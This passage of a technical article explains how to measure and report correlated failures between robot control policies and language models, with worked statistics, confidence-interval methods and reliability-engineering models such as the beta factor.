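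On a real robot, an operator can lay a saved image over the live one and move the objects until they line up. Recording the objects' positions also matters. ArmnetBench's operators varied these positions without recording them, so nobody can now tell where on the table the policies failed.

Conditions also drift during a test. *Mulligan* (2026) cites a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and then, after an unrelated change to the lab, in none of eight from identical starting positions. To spread such changes evenly across policies, *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) ran every policy from one starting position, in random order, before moving to the next position. The operator didn't know which policy was running.

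That order is right for comparing average success rates, but it can make policies fail on the same scenes for reasons unrelated to the scenes. If a motor overheats one afternoon, every policy does badly on that afternoon's scenes. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which introduced error consistency, describes the same problem in people who tire towards the end of an experiment, and recommends shuffling the order separately for each person. A robot tester could run the whole list again on another day in a new order, then match policy A's results from one day with policy B's from the other. If the two policies fail on the same scenes more often when their results come from the same day than from different days, the test conditions caused part of the overlap.

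### Why each policy needs several runs

A policy that picks its movements partly at random can fail and then succeed in the same scene. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) repeated one experiment ten times in identical simulated scenes, and the randomness in GR00T N1.5's movements alone shifted its success rate by 2% to 3%. On a real low-cost arm, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested the same trained policies twice on the same ten object placements and got different scores.

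Let p_A(x) be the chance that policy A fails in situation x, and p_B(x) the same for policy B. Averaging over the situations gives two joint failure rates:

- E[p_A p_B], for one run of A and one run of B
- E[p_A²], for one run of A and a fresh run of A

Comparing a retry of policy A with an attempt by a second policy matters because the retry requires no additional policy. A second policy is only worth adding for the failures it can rescue that a retry of A would not.

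Suppose each policy fails 80% of the time in a tenth of the scenes, its hard ones, and 5% of the time in the rest. Half of A's hard scenes are also hard for B. Each policy then fails in 12.5% of runs. Two runs of A both fail in

0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.066,

or 6.6% of scenes. For A and B, 5% of scenes are hard for both, 10% are hard for only one, and 85% are easy for both, so both fail in

0.05 × 0.8² + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.05² = 0.038,

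or 3.8% of scenes. Independence would give 0.125², or 1.6%.

| | Both runs fail | Dependence ratio | Phi | Second run succeeds where the first failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and a fresh run of A | 6.6% | 4.2 | 0.46 | 47% |
| A and B | 3.8% | 2.4 | 0.21 | 70% |
| independent policies | 1.6% | 1 | 0 | 88% |

With only one run of each policy, a tester would find a phi of 0.21 and might conclude that A and B have little in common. But two runs of the very same policy reach only 0.46, because chance decides many of the outcomes. B rescues 70 of every 100 failures, which sounds impressive until one notices that trying again with A rescues 47. (Both figures assume that someone resets the scene first.)

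The effect of chance can be removed by correlating the failure probabilities themselves:

r = (E[p_A p_B] − E[p_A]E[p_B]) / √(Var(p_A) Var(p_B)), where Var(p_A) = E[p_A²] − E[p_A]².

In the example, r is 0.44. It would be 1 if the same scenes were hard for both policies, however noisy their movements. Calculating r requires at least two runs of each policy on each scene. Huang and colleagues gave each model only one attempt per task, so we can't separate shared difficulty from luck in their results.

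Squaring A's observed failure rate in each scene overestimates E[p_A²], because it pairs every run with itself as well as with the others. If A fails in three of five runs of a scene, squaring 3/5 gives 36%. The correct estimate counts only pairs of different runs, which gives (3 × 2) / (5 × 4), or 30%. Over the whole example, with five runs per scene, the mistake would raise the estimate from 6.6% to 7.8% and make A look more consistent than it is.

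Every run of one policy can be paired with every run of another. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) did this with 38 language models that each answered every question five times, giving up to 25 pairings per question for each pair of models.

When the total number of runs is limited, adding new scenes improves precision more than repeating the same ones. With 1,000 runs of each policy in the example, the standard error of the joint failure rate is 0.6 percentage points for 1,000 scenes run once, 0.7 for 500 scenes run twice and about 1.1 for 200 scenes run five times. Two runs per scene is a reasonable default, since it increases the standard error only slightly and allows the comparison with a retry.

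### Intervals for grouped runs

Runs in the same scene resemble each other, so a confidence interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow. In the example with 200 scenes and five runs per policy, matching every run of A with every run of B gives 5,000 pairs. Treating these as 5,000 separate observations would give a 95% interval of about ±0.5 points around 3.8%, but the correct interval is about ±2.1 points.

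A bootstrap accounts for the grouping of runs by scene without special formulas. The tester draws 200 scenes at random, with replacement, from the original 200 and includes all runs of both policies from each scene drawn. The tester then recalculates the joint failure rate, the dependence ratio and phi, and repeats the procedure a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the values for each statistic is its 95% confidence interval.

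The unit to resample is the largest group whose members may depend on each other. Sawada and Kasahara resampled whole tasks, each with its ten configurations. In the simulated factory of *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), each job starts from whatever state the previous job left, so the unit has to be a complete run of many jobs. The paper warns that estimates from resampling runs can be unreliable when there are only a few. Tieman and Markou compared 703 pairs of models, but each model appeared in 37 of them, so they resampled the models instead of the pairs.

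Even a correct interval may be wide. According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, an interval around a true value of 0.5 spans about 0.2 after 400 trials, and more for models that are almost always right or almost always wrong. With few trials near those extremes, the bootstrap also tends to underestimate the consistency, because some resampled sets contain no errors from one model. In the same paper's interpretation, two equally accurate models would have an error consistency of 0.21 if one copied the other's result on 21% of trials and otherwise succeeded or failed independently.

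*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that robot comparisons usually use 10 to 60 trials, often with no statement about statistical validity. Fifty trials of the example's two policies would produce about two joint failures. Policies that fail independently would produce two or more about 18% of the time, so 50 trials are too few to distinguish correlated failures from independent ones.

Small differences also need a second complete run. At the middle level of disturbance, Sawada and Kasahara first found that π0.5 did 7 points worse under all disturbances combined than its results under each one alone suggested, and the interval excluded zero. When they repeated the test with a new seed, the gap was 3 points.

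A report should include each policy's failure rate, the joint failure rate, the dependence ratio, phi and the joint failure rate of each policy with itself, all with intervals. It can also include the z-test from the Knight–Leveson experiment as evidence of dependence. The most valuable item to publish is a file with one row per episode, listing the policy, situation, session, seed and outcome. Anyone can use it to add another policy, reweight the scenes for a different site or adjust for difficulty as Jo and colleagues did with language models.

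### More than two policies

Correlations between pairs of policies don't determine how often three or more fail together. The following table shows two tests of three policies, with an × for each failure.

| | Test 1: A | B | C | Test 2: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| scene 1 | | | | × | × | × |
| scene 2 | × | × | | × | | |
| scene 3 | × | | × | | × | |
| scene 4 | | × | × | | | × |

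In both tests, each of the three policies fails in two of four scenes, and each pair fails together in one. Every pair therefore has a phi of 0 and looks independent. But in the first test at least one policy succeeds in every scene, and in the second all three fail together in a quarter of the scenes. If the three were independent, they would all fail together in an eighth.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point with an equivalent example and then measures its practical effect across 67 language models from 21 providers. The main measure is the all-models-wrong rate, the share of questions that every model in the group gets wrong. No vote, router or other system that returns one of the models' answers can be right on those questions. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A perfect choice among the models' answers would therefore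 have solved 94.8%, compared with 83.6% for the best single model.

Chen compared the 5.2% of questions that every model got wrong with a prediction from the pairwise correlations. The prediction assumes that each model has a hidden score on every question and gets the question wrong when the score is too low. The score combines a part common to all models with a part specific to that model, both normally distributed. Fitting these assumptions to the pairs gives a prediction of 2.1%, so the actual rate is about 2.5 times as high. The 90% interval for this ratio is wide, from 1.7 to 3.4, because there were only 17 questions that every model got wrong. Allowing each pair its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%.

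The prediction underestimates how often all the models fail together, and the underestimate grows with the number of models. It is zero for two models, because the prediction was fitted to pairs. Chen attributes the growth to a small set of questions that every model gets wrong. As models are added, the predicted rate of total failure keeps falling, but the actual rate levels off at that set's share of the questions.

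Predictions of this kind require the correlation between the hidden scores rather than phi. Here that correlation was 0.78, while phi was only 0.53. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used phi by mistake, which made the true rate look 32 times too high.

The test format also changes the result. The 52 models tested on 130 multiple-choice science questions never all got the same question wrong. Chen removed the options and had 18 models answer in their own words, with five language models as judges. All 18 failed on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results. Answer options give even a weak model some chance of being right. A robot arm doesn't get a list of four grasps that includes a correct one, so the free-response result is probably the better guide.

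Testers should directly count how often all the policies in a group fail in the same scene. If they run each policy several times per scene, they can multiply the policies' failure rates within each scene and average the products across scenes. The result applies only to systems that use one policy throughout each attempt, unlike the Franka arm that switched between three.

### Joint failures too rare to count

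If N paired trials contain no joint failures, the joint failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million paired trials with no joint failures, or about 4.7 million if there is one. The trials also have to be in different situations, since running 1,000 scenes 3,000 times each would mostly measure how the policies perform in those 1,000 scenes.

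At a minute per run, three million runs of each policy would take one arm over 11 years, or a hundred arms about six weeks. Retraining either policy would mean starting the count again.

Running B only in the scenes where A failed saves slightly less than half of this work. If A fails once in 1,000 scenes, evaluators must show that B fails in fewer than one in 1,000 of the scenes where A failed. That requires 3,000 failures of A, which take three million runs to collect.

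Butler and Finelli made the general argument for measuring joint failures in 1991, with far stricter reliability targets in mind. They considered three programs that run once per second and vote, each failing once in a million executions. If the programs fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, they put the chance of a failure in any given hour at anywhere from zero to about 1%. Calculating the system's failure rate therefore requires measuring how often the programs fail together, but in a system that must be extremely reliable, joint failures are too rare to measure.

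A long test without joint failures can wrongly suggest independence. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often, a 100-year test would still have only about an 8% chance of showing a joint failure. This is why Butler and Finelli think that experiments can refute independence but can't establish it when failures are this rare.

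Many robot jobs don't need such low failure rates. For a warehouse arm that drops one parcel in a few thousand, a few thousand paired trials may be enough. The number of trials needed is a serious problem for robots that can injure people, and for any claim that multiplies two small failure rates.

### Stress tests, worst cases and common-cause factors

Stress tests make joint failures more common by concentrating on hard scenes. Suppose 1% of a site's scenes are dark. A tester runs 1,000 dark scenes, in which both policies fail together 50 times, and 1,000 ordinary ones, in which they never do. Dark scenes then contribute 1% × 5%, or 0.05%, to the site's joint failure rate. But seeing no joint failures in 1,000 ordinary scenes only shows that the rate in those scenes is below 0.3%. Because they make up 99% of the site's scenes, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to about 0.35%.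 So stress tests are good at exposing a poor backup policy, but they can't prove that a backup is good.

Real failures of a reliable pair of programs are too rare to count, so Chen and May (2014), in *A Diversity Model Based on Failure Distribution*, insert faults into each program, record which inputs then cause failures, and use the two patterns to estimate how often that particular pair would fail together. A learned policy has no lines of code in which to insert a fault. The nearest equivalent might be to leave certain scenes out of each policy's training data and see what fails, though this would test a weakened policy rather than the one for sale.

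Another option is to calculate the worst-case probability that both controllers fail together. *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2004) does this for a nuclear protection system. The hardware channel's failure rate was known for each type of demand, but only the overall failure rate was known for the software in the other channel. The method assigns as many software failures as possible to the demands on which the hardware is weakest, then to the next weakest, until all the software failures are assigned.

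For a robot, the channel with known weaknesses might be a mechanical or rule-based safety stop.

| Kind of scene | Share of all scenes | The safety stop fails in |
|---|---|---|
| dark | 1% | 10% |
| cluttered | 9% | 2% |
| ordinary | 90% | 0.1% |

The stop fails in 0.37% of scenes overall. Suppose the policy fails in 0.5% of scenes, and nobody knows which ones. In the worst case, all the policy's failures happen in the dark, where the stop fails 10% of the time, so both fail in 0.5% × 10%, or 0.05%, of scenes. This is about 27 times the rate under independence but a tenth of the policy's own failure rate. A careful assessor who knew only the two overall rates would have to allow for both failing in 0.37% of scenes.

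Bishop and colleagues assume that the two channels fail independently within one type of demand. That is plausible when every demand of a type relies on the same pumps and valves, but less plausible for "dark scenes", some of which are much darker than others. Using the stop's highest failure rate within each type, instead of its average, keeps the estimate conservative.

Reliability engineers often use a much simpler correction, the beta factor. Mastin (2015), in *Component Diversity and Minimizing Multiple Failures*, defines it as the fraction of failures that come from a common cause. If two units each fail with probability p, and a fraction β of those failures hits both at once, both fail with a probability of about

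βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If p is 0.1% and β is 5%, the probability that both controllers fail is 0.005%, about 50 times what it would be if they failed independently. Nearly all of that comes from the first term, which covers shared failures, so β affects the result far more than the rate of independent failures does.

Mastin notes that β is hard to determine without enough data. That data does not yet exist for policies. A paired test can supply a value, and in the worked example above, a β of 0.23 reproduces the joint failure rate of 3.8%. But applying that value to policies that fail once in 1,000 scenes would be risky, because β could rise as policies become more reliable, as failure correlation did in van der Meulen's contest programs. β is best used to test a safety argument. If the argument no longer holds when β is raised from 1% to 10%, it depends on a value that nobody knows.

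The owner of a mixed fleet can limit the damage from common causes without estimating their probability. Mastin gives the example of nine rockets built from three brands each of nose, body and tail. Spreading the brands evenly limits a flaw in one brand to three rockets. Spreading the combinations as well limits a bad match between one body and one tail to two. A robot owner could do the same with backbones, cameras and grippers if the vendors disclose what they use.

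### What a pass-or-fail score leaves out

Dropping a sponge and breaking a glass both count as failures, but they differ in severity. If two policies often fail together but one always fails harmlessly, that one may still be a valuable backup. Testers can record the severity of each failure and report a separate joint failure rate for the dangerous ones. That rate will be based on fewer cases, so estimating it will take more trials.

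Graded scores, such as the share of a task completed, can reduce the number of robot trials needed to compare policies. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case where establishing a difference between policies took 80 pass-or-fail trials but 18 with graded scores. Evaluating a backup policy still requires pass-or-fail results, though, because two policies that each complete 60% of a task leave it unfinished.

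When policies vote, it also matters whether they fail in the same way. Tieman and Markou split the overlap into two rates that multiply together: how often both models are wrong when at least one is, and how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. To measure the second rate, a robot tester could record which object the arm took, or where it ended up, and count how often two failures match.

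The kind of mistake a policy makes is less useful for predicting whether a backup will work. In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026), π0.5 failed in 125 of 150 trials, mostly by choosing the wrong object, and another system, TiPToP, failed in 77, mostly through bad planning. If both systems faced the same 150 trials, they must have failed together in at least 52, even though their main types of mistake differed. Labels are also incomplete in practice. Ly and Le couldn't determine the stage at which the attempt failed for 9 of UniVLA's 35 failures and 16 of OpenVLA's 110.

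If a robot can switch policies partway through an attempt, the timing of a failure also matters. A log of only final results omits this timing, so testers should record when each attempt first went wrong. In simulation, they should also save the state at regular intervals so that another policy can start from a saved state.

A single score can also cover too much at once, as in object detection, where one camera image may contain many objects. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, give the example of an image with a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors both find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. If the score covers the whole image, both detectors fail, and adding the second one seems useless. If each object is scored separately, two of the three are found by at least one detector, and one is found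 by both.

Nagao and Machida turn these shares into two measures. For each image, they list every real object and every false detection by any detector. *Cov_OD* is the share of this list that at least one detector gets right, and *Cer_OD* is the share that all detectors get right, both averaged over the images. Any method of combining the detectors must score between the two. Subtracting *Cov_OD* from 1 gives the joint failure rate per object.

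They tested the measures on 2,000 images from the driving simulator CARLA.

| Detectors on the same images | All make at least one error in the image | All are wrong about the object |
|---|---|---|
| one | 31.1% | 19.4% |
| two | 29.0% | 9.6% |
| five | 22.9% | 4.4% |

The second detector halved the joint failure rate when failures were counted per object, but it brought almost no benefit when they were counted per image. Using the first detector again with a second camera 30 cm to the side helped less, leaving 15.5% of objects wrong.

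The measures also allow a rough check for dependence, which Nagao and Machida don't make. The two detectors' error rates must add up to (1 − *Cov_OD*) + (1 − *Cer_OD*), and their product is largest when they are equal, which sets a minimum for the dependence ratio. The ratio is at least 4.1 for YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, two detectors from one family, and at least 1.8 for FCOS and SSD, which have different architectures and the highest *Cov_OD* of the 21 pairs tested. The true ratios for missed objects may be higher, because a false detection by one detector alone counts as a case that the other got right, which makes the pair look more diverse. For a car, missing a pedestrian and braking for a shadow should be counted separately anyway.

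A high *Cov_OD* doesn't guarantee a better system, because the system still has to pick the right detections. When the researchers accepted every object that any detector reported, adding a fifth detector raised *Cov_OD* from 0.950 to 0.956 but lowered the standard accuracy score from 0.588 to 0.563.

The same scoring would suit robot tasks with several parts, such as packing four snacks into a box. If one policy always leaves out the crisps and another always leaves out the chocolate, both fail the full task every time, yet between them they can pack everything. Steps that depend on each other need more care. A policy that never opens the drawer hasn't shown whether it could have put the spoon inside, so testers should mark the second step as not attempted instead of failed. They should also start some trials with the drawer already open.
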